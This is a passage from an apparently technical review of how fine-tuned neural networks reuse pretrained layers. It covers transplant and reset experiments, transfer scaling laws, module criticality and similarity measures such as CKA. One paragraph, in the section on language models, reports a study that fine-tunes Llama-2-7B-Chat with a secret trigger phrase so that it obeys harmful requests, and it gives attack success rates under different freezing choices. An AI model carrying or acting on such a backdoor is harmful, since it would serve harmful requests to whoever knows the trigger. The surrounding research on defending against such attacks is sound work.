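| Lymph-node slides (327,680) | ResNet-50 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 92% |
| | DeiT | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | −12% |

Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies were right about an unusual case, in which a convolutional network learns from a large dataset that looks very unlike ImageNet. Pretraining adds almost nothing there, and they attribute most of this small gain to scale. In nearly every other case, the gain is larger and comes mostly from reused features rather than scale. It grows when the new dataset is small, when its images resemble ImageNet, and when the network has less knowledge built in. Larger networks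 also gain slightly more.

This reconciles most of the evidence, but two details don't fit well. The ResNet-50 result on lymph-node slides supports the claim that scale explains small gains, but on chest X-rays the rescaled network did no better than an ordinary random one. The second mismatch is larger: Raghu and colleagues found that scale kept 73% of the gain with only 10,000 retinal images, while Matsoukas and colleagues found that it kept 7% with 3,662 images of the same kind and the same type of network. Dataset size cannot explain this difference, because reused features should also have mattered with 10,000 images. The two studies used different scores (Matsoukas and colleagues graded the severity of the disease in five steps) and different training recipes, and either could be responsible.

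The apparent benefit of pretraining depends partly on how the scratch run is set up. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) applied the same share formula to T5-Small, a language model with 60 million weights, on six later tasks. Pretraining on removing duplicates from random sequences gave 65% of the gain from pretraining on real text. Random weights with the same means and standard deviations as that pretrained model gave 39%. T5 also has scaling factors in front of its attention layers, which normally start at 1. Lowering only that starting value, without pretraining, gave 21% of the gain on average. On a summarization task, a starting value of 0.2 raised the score from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 35.8 for full pretraining. This change requires no pretraining, so this part of the apparent benefit comes from a poor scratch baseline rather than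 from old features.

Other experiments on transformers suggest a smaller role for scale. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of their pretrained networks, which changes the position of each value but not the values themselves, and accuracy dropped dramatically. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) first trained vision transformers on abstract sequences, and shuffling the weights removed the gains from that training. A better-chosen starting scale in the scratch runs might explain the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

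In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled all twelve layers of BERT, a language model, before fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples. On average, the shuffled model did little better than one starting from random weights, so the gain from pretraining depended on how the layers worked together. But shuffling also puts each layer's scale in the wrong place, and Wu and colleagues found that scale helps only if it is right for each part of the network. Using one common scale for the whole model did almost nothing. The shuffling experiment is therefore good evidence against a general benefit from well-scaled layers, but weaker evidence against scale having any benefit.

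### Which old layers matter

In their main experiment, Tamkin and colleagues kept BERT's first k layers, reinitialized the layers above them, and fine-tuned the whole model. They did this for every k from 0 to 12, with 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatical. The grammar task had too few examples for the largest size.

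The importance of a layer changed with the amount of new data. With many examples, the early layers provided most of the benefit. With few examples, keeping only the early layers helped less, and the network also needed the old middle and late layers, except on the film reviews with 500 examples. A plausible reason is that a large dataset lets the network learn new later layers that make use of the early ones, and a small dataset does not. Learning dependence therefore isn't a fixed property of a layer, since the same early layers can help a great deal with 50,000 examples and almost not at all with 500.

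Which layers mattered most also depended on the task. When Tamkin and colleagues reinitialized or preserved blocks of three layers, nearly all the benefit for question answering came from the first four layers. For film reviews, losing the middle layers did the most harm, and for grammaticality the effects were spread more evenly across layers. BERT has connections that carry information around each layer, so it can learn to ignore a random layer that does harm. This makes the comparisons fairer than in the network that Yosinski and colleagues used, where all information must pass through the random layers.

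Tamkin and colleagues also tried to predict each layer's importance by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to do the new task from the layer's frozen representation. Probes on the first six layers did little better than chance on all three tasks, yet preserving those layers and reinitializing all the others greatly improved fine-tuning. The early layers made the answers much easier to learn, even though the probes could barely extract them. The probing and reinitialization results agreed better when there were few examples, as one would expect if fine-tuning changes the network very little in that case.

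In image networks, how much each pretrained layer helps depends on the architecture. Matsoukas and colleagues transferred the pretrained weights up to layer n and gave the layers above random weights of matching scale, so that differences between values of n could not be due to scale. The plain vision transformer gained sharply from its early layers, and its first five blocks alone did about as well as all twelve. In the convolutional networks, each additional transferred layer brought a modest benefit on small datasets and almost none on large ones.

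Which layers matter also depends on the pretraining data. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, the first phase of training contained no images, so the early layers of the vision transformers had no opportunity to learn visual features. Almost all the useful structure was in the late layers. Jiang and colleagues found that which type of layer helps most can also depend on the later task. After the same kind of abstract pretraining, attention layers helped most with pure computer code, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, helped most with English. A claim that later learning depends on "the early layers" may therefore not hold for a different network, pretraining dataset or new task.

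### When two tasks share their answers

A transplant can also succeed because the old and new tasks happen to have correlated answers. In *An Empirical Study of Task and Feature Correlations in the Reuse of Pre-trained Models*, Mohamud and Brink (2026) built a test that let them control this correlation. Each image shows two digits side by side. A network first learns to name the left digit. The experimenters then freeze some or all of its hidden layers and retrain the rest of the network to name the right digit. The right digit is the same as the left one with probability β and is otherwise random, so the correlation between the two sets of answers is exactly β.

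Accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with β for both a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one. Retraining more layers improved accuracy, especially when β was low. Mohamud and Brink suggest using retraining performance to judge whether tasks are correlated. They probably are if a network performs well after retraining only its last layer, and probably are not if its performance collapses.

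But some of the rise can occur without any representation of the right digit. If β is 0.5, a network that always gives the left digit as its answer will be correct 55% of the time (half the time because the digits match by design, plus a tenth of the other half by chance). High accuracy with frozen layers could therefore come from a shortcut. In an example with real photographs, a network trained to separate dogs from cats also separated camels from beds very well without retraining, perhaps because dogs and camels are more often outdoors. It did slightly worse than chance at separating coffee from coins until its last layer was retrained on that task.

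At the other extreme, with β at zero, accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing. The first task did not require the network to represent the right digit, but the network's random starting weights passed on some information about that digit, and training did not remove it. Mohamud and Brink then set the starting weights for the right half of the image to zero. With two handwritten digits, retraining the output layer still gave about 49% accuracy, apparently because the small random disturbances of training had let some information back in. So a score above chance does not show that the new task used anything the network had learned from the old one. A fair test also needs frozen layers that were never trained, like the random ones in the experiments by Yosinski and colleagues.

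### Counting the gain in data

A share of the gain depends on the score used to measure it. One point of accuracy may be easy to gain near 60% and very hard to gain near 99%, so the same pretrained layers can seem more or less valuable depending on the accuracy range of the comparison. Converting the gain into an amount of training data partly avoids this problem.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) defined the effective data transferred, D_T, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. Suppose a model pretrained on English text is fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python code. D_T is the number of extra characters of Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to reach the same error on new code. In one of their examples, a model with 40 million weights was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and D_T was about 1,000 times D_F. D_T measures learning dependence for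 the whole pretrained network, in characters instead of updates.

Across models and datasets that each varied in size by several orders of magnitude, they found that

D_T ≈ k · D_F^α · N^β,

where N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. (This β has nothing to do with the correlation in the digit experiment.)

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
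|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times (10^0.38) as much effective data, D_T, from text pretraining. Ten times more Python data, D_F, raises D_T only by a factor of about 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining therefore matters less, relative to the new data, as the new data grows. The fit is rough for individual models. For the example with 40 million weights, it gives a ratio of about 470, but the measured ratio was about 1,000.

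Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the pretraining data is to the new data, with a smaller α meaning closer. They suggest that β depends on the type of model and the new task, because it was the same for both kinds of pretraining. Both suggestions are based on transfer to a single programming language, Python. They ruled out one trivial explanation, that the English text contained enough stray Python to account for the results. The largest models performed as if about 0.3% of the text had been Python. If the text had contained that much, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data, but it increased it 4.5 times.

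The formula applies only when new data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as at most a tenth of the data a model needs to get within about 1% of its best possible error. Beyond that, more data hardly changes the error, so a tiny difference in error between two models converts into a very large and unreliable difference in data.

Researchers can also measure partial transfer by how much training data it saves. Jiang and colleagues trained models on abstract sequences and then on C4, a large collection of web text. With full transfer, the models needed 55% of the text to match a model trained from scratch on all of it. With only the feed-forward layers transferred, they needed 42%, so discarding the old attention layers saved more data.

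### When pretraining gets in the way

The smallest models in the study by Hernandez and colleagues did worse with pretraining than from scratch when they had a lot of Python to train on. For models with about a million weights, this happened above roughly 100 million characters. Some never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, on the idea that pretraining hardens the weights so that they adapt less well to new data. In the formula for the share of gain kept, the gain is then negative because full transfer does worse than training from scratch.

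In the linear model of Tahir and colleagues, any harm from pretraining disappears once data is plentiful, so the model does not predict ossification. Ossification must therefore come from something the model leaves out or from the training procedure. Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for training from scratch on English. They say that better tuning might fix the problem and that large models might not have it.

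The ossification experiments measured only how well the models learned Python. They didn't test whether the models kept their English, which is a question about inheritance, so they aren't evidence that hardened weights make old features durable. A network could lose its old features and still be in a poor position to learn new ones.

Later work has used "ossification" more loosely. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports that pretraining on unlabelled molecules helped less as the labelled dataset for the new task grew, and suggests ossification as the reason. But one would expect this even without ossification, because enough new data makes almost any head start redundant. The distinctive sign of ossification is that the pretrained network does worse than one trained from scratch.

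Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added the amount of pretraining, which Hernandez and colleagues had not varied. He took 15 checkpoints of a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion weights and fine-tuned each of them on small samples from five datasets. He described the error after fine-tuning with a formula from earlier work on images:

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E.

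Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that training cannot remove. The exponents differ from those in the formula for D_T. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the bracket that remains however long pretraining lasts. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of an invented world. It was only 0.55 for a cat genome, and Barnett attributes this low value to the genome having little structure for any model to learn.

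The fitted values imply that further pretraining would help little on some of these datasets. After the full 143,000 steps, the pretraining term makes up about 2% of the bracket for the invented encyclopedia and about 20% for the mathematics papers, so even unlimited further pretraining could lower the removable error by only those amounts. Similarly, Neyshabur and colleagues found that image networks fine-tuned from a checkpoint saved before the end of pretraining could reach the same final accuracy. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that, across several image tasks, the amount of pretraining data affected the final result more than model size did, and much more than the amount of fine-tuning data.

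Barnett's formula cannot represent ossification, because its pretraining term can only shrink as p grows. It would therefore fit badly wherever extra pretraining does harm. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), for example, transformers learned from abstract sequences before learning to predict molecular properties, and too much pretraining hurt the later learning. Transferring only the attention layers and reinitializing the feed-forward layers kept most of the benefit, which generally held up better as pretraining grew longer. This means at least part of the harm came from the pretrained feed-forward weights.

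## What happens when a trained layer is returned to an earlier state?

Reinitializing old layers before a network learns a new task tests whether the learning depends on them. After learning ends, experimenters can also restore one layer's weights from an earlier point and test the network without retraining it. The drop in performance then measures only how much the network relies on what the layer has learned since that point, because the reset preserves whatever the layer already contained.

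The two-weight network shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a pretrained feature has strength a = 1, its connection to a new output starts at b = 0, and the new output should equal x. Training ends with a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. Resetting a to 1 gives an output of 0.79x, with an error of 5% of the target's variance. Replacing a with a near-zero weight of 0.03 raises the error to 95%. The whole output passes through this feature, and having it made the output much faster to learn, but the reset does little harm because the feature was almost complete before the new learning began.

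### Starting weights and fresh random weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced the procedure for image networks. They saved checkpoints before training and after each pass through the data. After training, they reset one layer to its weights from a chosen checkpoint, left the others unchanged, and measured the error on new images. In a separate test, they gave the layer fresh random weights, drawn from the same distribution as its starting weights. They call a layer ambient if the change makes almost no difference and critical if it hurts performance. In the journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) use "robust" instead of "ambient". They set no numerical threshold because the contrast between the two kinds of layer was sharp.

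One of their networks had three hidden layers of 256 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced the network to guessing. But when they restored a layer's own starting weights, which were just as random, performance suffered badly only for the first layer. The first layer had probably learned to work with the particular random weights above it. The upper layers also changed during training, but the network could work without those changes as long as each layer it reset had its original starting weights. A network can therefore rely heavily on a layer that contains nothing it has learned.

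Wider networks had more ambient layers, but this trend was weaker on CIFAR10, a harder set of small photographs in ten categories. In VGG, a plain convolutional network, the critical layers were again near the input, while in ResNets they were spread throughout. A ResNet has several stages made up of blocks, and most blocks have a skip connection that carries their input past them unchanged. The first block of a stage usually changes the size of the image, so its skip connection has to transform the input. Critical layers tended to be at the start of a stage. Many of the other blocks could be given fresh random weights with little harm to the network, probably because most of the signal bypassed them through the skip connections.

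The table gives error rates in percent for all blocks except the first in each stage. The third column gives the average error after resetting one block at a time. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which all these blocks either stayed at their random starting weights or were absent.

| Images and network | Intact | One block reset | All frozen from the start | All absent from the start |
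|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet50 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet152 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

Resetting a single block harms performance less in the deeper network, where each block is one of many. But layers that are ambient individually may not be ambient together. Resetting all these ambient blocks at once badly damaged the deeper ResNets, as did resetting everything above the first layer in a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers. About half the layers could be reset together if they were chosen carefully, for example by taking every other one. The layers may partly duplicate one another's work, or each reset may cause a small distortion and the network can tolerate only a limited number of them. In either case, an ambient layer may still be doing something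 useful.

The frozen networks show that reliance and learning dependence can differ widely. The finished ResNet152 needed the changes in these blocks, taken together, to classify CIFAR10. But a ResNet152 trained with the blocks frozen learned the task in its remaining layers and reached an error of 9.2%, only 0.7 points worse than normal. On ImageNet, freezing the blocks raised the ResNet50's error by almost ten points, so learning did depend on changing them. The frozen network also did worse than one without those blocks, which means that the random blocks hindered it in addition to leaving it with fewer layers to train.

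### Why a reset can fail when nothing has been lost

A large drop in performance is also hard to interpret. Suppose the two-weight network starts with a = 2 and b = 0.5, so it already outputs x correctly. Weight decay evens out the two weights while training keeps their product close to 1, so they end up near a = b = 1. The network's behaviour has hardly changed. But if an experimenter resets a to 2, the output doubles, and the error is as large as if the network had output 0. Performance drops because b has adjusted to a, even though the network has learned nothing new about x.

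Something like this seems to happen in real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained some ResNet50s with weight decay and batch normalization, which standardises the activity within a layer. For many layers in these networks, resetting to the weights from after the first pass through the data hurt performance more than resetting to the starting weights. Resetting to the later weights discards less training, so lost learning can't explain the extra harm. They suggest that early training changes some weights drastically and later training rebalances them. On CIFAR10, a few layers were very far from their starting weights after the first pass, but on ImageNet the connection was less clear.

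In the transplants by Yosinski and colleagues, separating layers that had trained together lowered accuracy even though the new upper layers could train afterwards. A reset should be even more vulnerable to this problem because it allows no retraining. One remedy would be to hold the reset layer fixed and briefly retrain its neighbours. If performance recovered quickly, the mismatch between layers probably caused the drop. If it did not, the layer had probably learned something the others could not easily replace.

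### How far back a layer can go

A full reset gives only one point of comparison. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, measured how far back a layer could move before performance failed. Their unit is a module, usually a single layer without its nonlinear step. If θ⁰ stands for the module's starting weights and θᶠ for its final ones, the points on the straight line between them are

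θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ,

where α = 1 is the trained module and α = 0 a complete reset. At each point they also add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, to find out how precise the weights have to be. Module criticality is

μ = min α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ².

Here ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖ is the straight-line distance between the starting and final weights. The minimum is over all values of α and σ between 0 and 1 that keep the network's average training error at or below a chosen limit, with every other module at its final weights. A module has low criticality if its weights can be moved most of the way back to their starting values and still tolerate a lot of noise.

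Suppose two modules have each moved a distance of 10. The first still works with only 10% of that movement (α = 0.1) and noise of 0.05, which gives (0.1 × 10 / 0.05)² = 400. The second works only with at least 80% of its movement (α = 0.8) and noise of 0.01, which gives (0.8 × 10 / 0.01)² = 640,000. The second value is larger because the network depends on much more of that module's movement and tolerates less noise in it.

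In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, Chatterji and colleagues found that resetting most modules to their starting weights had little effect, but one convolutional layer in the second stage was clearly critical. The pattern was similar with another initialization method and another training algorithm. They could not tell whether a module was critical from how far its weights had moved or from the spectrum of those weights, which describes how strongly the module stretches its input in different directions.

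Criticality was designed to predict how well a network generalizes, meaning how close its error on new images is to its error on training images. The sum of criticality over all modules put 28 of the 36 possible pairs among nine networks in the right order, both on CIFAR10 and on a version with 100 categories. Six other measures, including the number of weights, did worse. This is decent evidence that criticality measures a real property of the finished network, but it doesn't show whether later learning built on the critical modules. The formula gives a score of zero to any module whose weights never changed, even if every other layer depends on its output.

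### Resetting fine-tuned layers to their pretrained weights

In transfer learning, the earlier state is a pretrained layer rather than a random one, so a reset undoes only what fine-tuning changed. Neyshabur and colleagues extended module criticality to this case. They followed both the straight line back to the pretrained weights and the path that training took, using saved checkpoints for the latter. They made the noise proportional to the size of the module's weights. They also found that the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy was a better starting point than the last one.

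Neyshabur and colleagues applied this to a network fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The pattern of critical modules resembled the one in ordinary training, except that the last layer was also critical. This is unsurprising, since the last layer has to output diagnoses that weren't part of the pretraining task. The range of weights that worked became narrower towards the output, which they take as a sign that later layers are more specialised for the new task. However, the first convolutional layer was also critical, so distance from the input doesn't fully explain which layers are critical.

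Matsoukas and colleagues reset one layer at a time in networks fine-tuned on their medical datasets. Networks that started from pretrained weights had few critical layers. In the ResNet50, these were the final layers and those where the scale of the image changes. Vision transformers were robust to resetting at almost every layer, though the changes just after the input were larger with more data.

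When only the first few blocks of a vision transformer started with pretrained weights and the rest started with random weights of matching scale, critical layers (those whose reset lowers performance) often appeared where the pretrained weights ended. A layer there has to connect pretrained features to randomly initialized layers. Moving the boundary moves the critical layers, so their position in a fine-tuned network shows where the network had to adapt, not which layers other learning depends on. Matsoukas and colleagues accordingly interpret a performance drop after a reset as a sign that the network did not reuse the pretrained weights well.

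In transplant experiments with the vision transformer DeiT, learning depended heavily on the early pretrained blocks and barely at all on the late ones. Yet resetting fine-tuned blocks to their pretrained weights did little harm in either group, so the reset results alone don't distinguish the two. The early blocks were robust because their pretrained weights already nearly suited the new task, and the late blocks because the network hardly needed them.

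### Language models

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat models separately on each of five datasets. They then reset groups of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much the error rose on the dataset's own test examples. For a given model, the ranking of layers by this rise was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 (1 would be an identical order). Resets raised error most in layers whose representations had differed most from those of neighbouring layers before fine-tuning.

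They then used that difference to choose five layers to freeze during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to obey harmful requests that contained a secret phrase. The attack succeeded 35% of the time when every layer could change, 17.7% when five layers that differed little from their neighbours were frozen, and 9% when the five that differed most were frozen. So freezing hindered new learning most in the layers that a reset would be expected to pick out. This supports the method, but it tests whether learning depends on being able to change a layer, not on what the layer already contained.

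Other results fit this pattern less well. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) swapped blocks of layers between base models and versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Swapping early or late layers tended to lower performance, while swapping middle layers sometimes raised it slightly. The researchers suggest that late layers are more tightly coupled to their neighbours. But on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo2-13B lowered accuracy by only 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Differences this small could easily be noise. Base models can already answer many MMLU questions, so the test is not very sensitive to what fine-tuning changes. Liu and colleagues tested each model on the task it had just learned, which is a better way to locate that learning.

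Zhao and colleagues also found that the middle layers were the best place to add new learning. Training small added matrices in only one inner fifth of OLMo2-7B gave a score of 37.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, while spreading a similar number of trainable weights over all layers gave 28%. Judging by the swaps alone, one would have expected changes to the middle layers to matter least.

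*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) tests a block's importance by storing its weights at low precision instead of restoring earlier ones. This damages what the block learned earlier as well as what it learned recently. The paper reports that the critical block depends on the combination of model and task, which seems to contradict the stable rankings that Liu and colleagues found. Both results could be right if different tasks rely on different layers while fine-tuning tends to make its important changes in the same ones.

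### What resets can say about representational depth

If later learning builds on a layer's early representation, the finished network should still work when the layer is returned to its early state, and should fail when the layer loses that state. Resetting the layer to its early state tests only the first part of this prediction, so testing the second requires replacing the layer's weights with fresh random ones.

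| Reset to pretrained weights | Fresh random weights | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Little harm | The network can do without this layer's weights, at least while the others are intact |
| Little harm | Great harm | The network relies on the layer much as it was before fine-tuning |
| Great harm | Great harm | The network relies on later changes, or neighbouring layers have adapted to them |

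Representational depth predicts the result in the middle row, but other causes can produce it too. A network can rely on old weights that were only ever random numbers, as the digit network did. To rule this out, an experimenter can also restore the layer's weights from before pretraining. If the network works with the pretrained weights but not with the earlier ones, it probably relies on something the layer learned during pretraining, unless neighbouring layers have simply adapted to the layer's new scale.

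Even then, the result only measures whether the network relies on the old features. It might have learned the new task just as quickly without them, as the ResNet152 with frozen blocks nearly did on CIFAR10. The result also doesn't explain why the old weights still work. They may have lasted because later learning needed them, because updates were small by the time fine-tuning began, or because fine-tuning was lazy and hardly changed the hidden layers.

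## Do similarity scores show how much a fine-tuned network has inherited?

Resetting a layer tests whether a network can still work with its old weights. Similarity scores compare the layer's activity instead, which is closer to what inheritance means. The experimenter runs the same n inputs through the network before and after fine-tuning and records one layer's activity each time. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The experimenter then subtracts each column's average and reduces the two tables to a single score.

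Comparing the tables column by column would be too strict, because a network can spread the same features differently over its units without losing any. Every score therefore ignores some kinds of change, and which kinds it ignores largely determines what it can show.

### Canonical correlation and CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The weights can rescale any direction, so a low-variance feature counts as much as a high-variance one.

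In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. CCA is such a score, so with 1,000 images and 2,048 units it would generally give a perfect score to two unrelated networks. Of its variants, SVCCA first discards the weakest directions, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity.

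Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Its usual, linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one table varies with a unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1. The same number comes from working out how alike each pair of inputs is within each representation, then comparing the two sets of answers. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction relative to the others does not.

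Suppose X holds two uncorrelated features with variances 9 and 1. Up to a factor of n that cancels, ‖XᵀX‖ is √(81 + 1), or about 9.06. If Y keeps only the strong feature, CKA is 81 / (9.06 × 9), or about 0.99. If Y keeps only the weak one, CKA is 1 / (9.06 × 1), or about 0.11. CCA is 1 in both cases, because the surviving feature is matched perfectly and the missing one doesn't affect the score.

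Fine-tuning is more likely to replace a feature than to just remove it. If an unrelated feature of equal variance replaces the weak feature, CKA is 81/82, again about 0.99. If it replaces the strong feature, CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. CCA is now 0.5 in both cases. In this example, CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance, so the strong feature counts 81 times as much as the weak one.

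### Features learned early count for more

This weighting can mislead because variance doesn't always reflect importance. In the small network that learned an easy and a hard property of its input, the easy one explained about ten times as much of the activity, although the network computed both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) report many more such experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They gave each feature the same role, predicting exactly one output, and varied how and when the network learned it.

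Features that a network learned earlier generally took up more of the variance in its representations. Common features did too. A feature present in half the training examples took up more variance than an equally difficult one present in a tenth of them, even when the network had mastered both. A feature can therefore carry more weight in CKA because the network learned it early or because it appeared often in the training data, even if no later learning builds on it.

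If an early feature has a variance of 9 and a late one a variance of 1, fine-tuning can destroy the late one and still leave a similarity score of 0.99. A researcher would probably conclude that the network had inherited nearly everything. Destroying the early feature instead would bring the score close to zero, even though the damage to the outputs could be the same.

The change in variance during training can also mislead. The easy property's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was improving fastest on the hard property. The network did not need the easy property to compute the hard one, because the two depended on separate inputs and fed separate outputs. Yet the growth could be mistaken for later learning building on an early feature.

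Lampinen and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. RSA comes from neuroscience and, like CKA, compares how two systems arrange the same inputs. Two networks that both computed hard features could have a lower RSA similarity score with each other than with a network that computed only easy ones.

The bias has exceptions. Some ResNets represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though they learned colour first. In small networks, one common training algorithm combined with dropout (randomly silencing units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature.

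Variance is also relevant to later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using labels that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers favoured the easy one. The two-weight model can explain this, because new connections learn faster from a feature that is already strong. So future learning may well use a high-variance feature, but the feature's variance doesn't show that past learning used it.

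### Where fine-tuned networks change

Most comparisons find that fine-tuning changes later layers more than early ones. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that the early layers of fine-tuned translation models were almost perfectly aligned with the pretrained model. Between models fine-tuned for different languages, CKA was often above 0.95 on the source side, even at layer 36, but sometimes fell below 0.20 on the target side. A layer's similarity score therefore depends on which activity the experimenter records.

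*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) compared every layer of a fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, with every layer of the original. The fine-tuned model's later layers produced a summary of the text that did not resemble any original layer's, so fine-tuning had not simply moved an old representation to a different layer.

Fine-tuning changes more of the network's layers for some tasks and pretraining datasets than for others. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tuned small slices of a language model's weights. On two paraphrase-recognition tasks, CKA remained high in all layers up to the final one, which the paper describes as lazy training. On film-review sentiment and grammaticality, the upper layers changed more as the slices grew. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found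 the biggest differences in the deeper layers of vision transformers, but models pretrained on two very large image collections also changed a lot in their earlier layers.

High similarity between a fine-tuned network and its pretrained original is weaker evidence of inheritance in early layers than in late ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar representations even when networks train on different datasets, while later layers do not. A fine-tuned network's early layers could therefore resemble the pretrained ones partly because almost any training on images produces similar representations there.

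How much a layer changes is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment, question answering and translation (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). The largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They then estimated how much each connection between components mattered by masking the relevant words in the input and approximating the effect on the output. To check the approximation, they replaced the activity in the highest-ranked connections, which harmed performance far more than replacing it in the same number of randomly chosen connections. The layers whose attention patterns had changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections, and overall the size of the change was only weakly related to importance.

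### Similarity and the gain from pretraining

If later learning builds on inherited features, the networks that change least during fine-tuning might gain the most from pretraining. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) tested this on seven medical datasets in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on either ImageNet or RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images. They measured the CCA similarity between each layer's representations before and after fine-tuning, and compared it with the network's gain in AUC over a randomly initialized one.

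Similarity scores were not correlated with the gains from pretraining in any layer, for either kind of pretraining. This is only modest evidence that they are unrelated, because each comparison had seven datasets and some gains were very uncertain. For example, ImageNet pretraining raised AUC by 0.6 points on thyroid scans, while results for the same method varied by about 7 points between splits of the data. The gains did cover a wide range, though, since ImageNet pretraining raised AUC by 9.1 points on breast scans and 9.7 on lymph-node slides.

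Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that reusing features in the early layers may not be the only source of the benefit, which is plausible because well-scaled weights can also help. But the lack of correlation between similarity and the gain in AUC is not evidence against feature reuse, because similarity measures inheritance and the gain measures learning dependence. A network may keep old features that the new task never needed, as happens in lazy training. It may also use old features to learn quickly and then reshape them, which would produce a large gain and a low similarity.

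Their comparison of the two kinds of pretraining gave a stranger result. After both networks had trained on the same knee scans, their representations were less alike than before, and less alike than those of two untrained networks. Yet the fine-tuned networks made errors on the same images more often than chance would predict. Two untrained networks can score fairly high because both process the same images and even random layers preserve some of the images' structure, so a score well above zero is not evidence of shared learning.

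### The same function with a different score, and the reverse

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how easily CKA can fall when nothing important has changed. Take two identical copies of a representation of n inputs and move a single point, x, further and further away in one copy. CKA then approaches

(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √d,

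where the lengths are distances from the centre before the move and d is the effective number of dimensions that the activity occupies. With 10,000 inputs, a point of average length and 25 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.0005. The other 9,999 points still have exactly the same arrangement.

The shift doesn't necessarily change the network's output. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also showed that moving a whole class of inputs can lower CKA while the same boundary still separates the classes by the same margin. They then trained networks to produce chosen CKA values, high or low, across several layers without substantially changing the networks' behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde and colleagues, describes these results.

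These constructions are deliberate, and fine-tuning does not optimize for a CKA value, but outliers also occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks. Recomputing the score without the most extreme inputs is an easy way to check for this effect.

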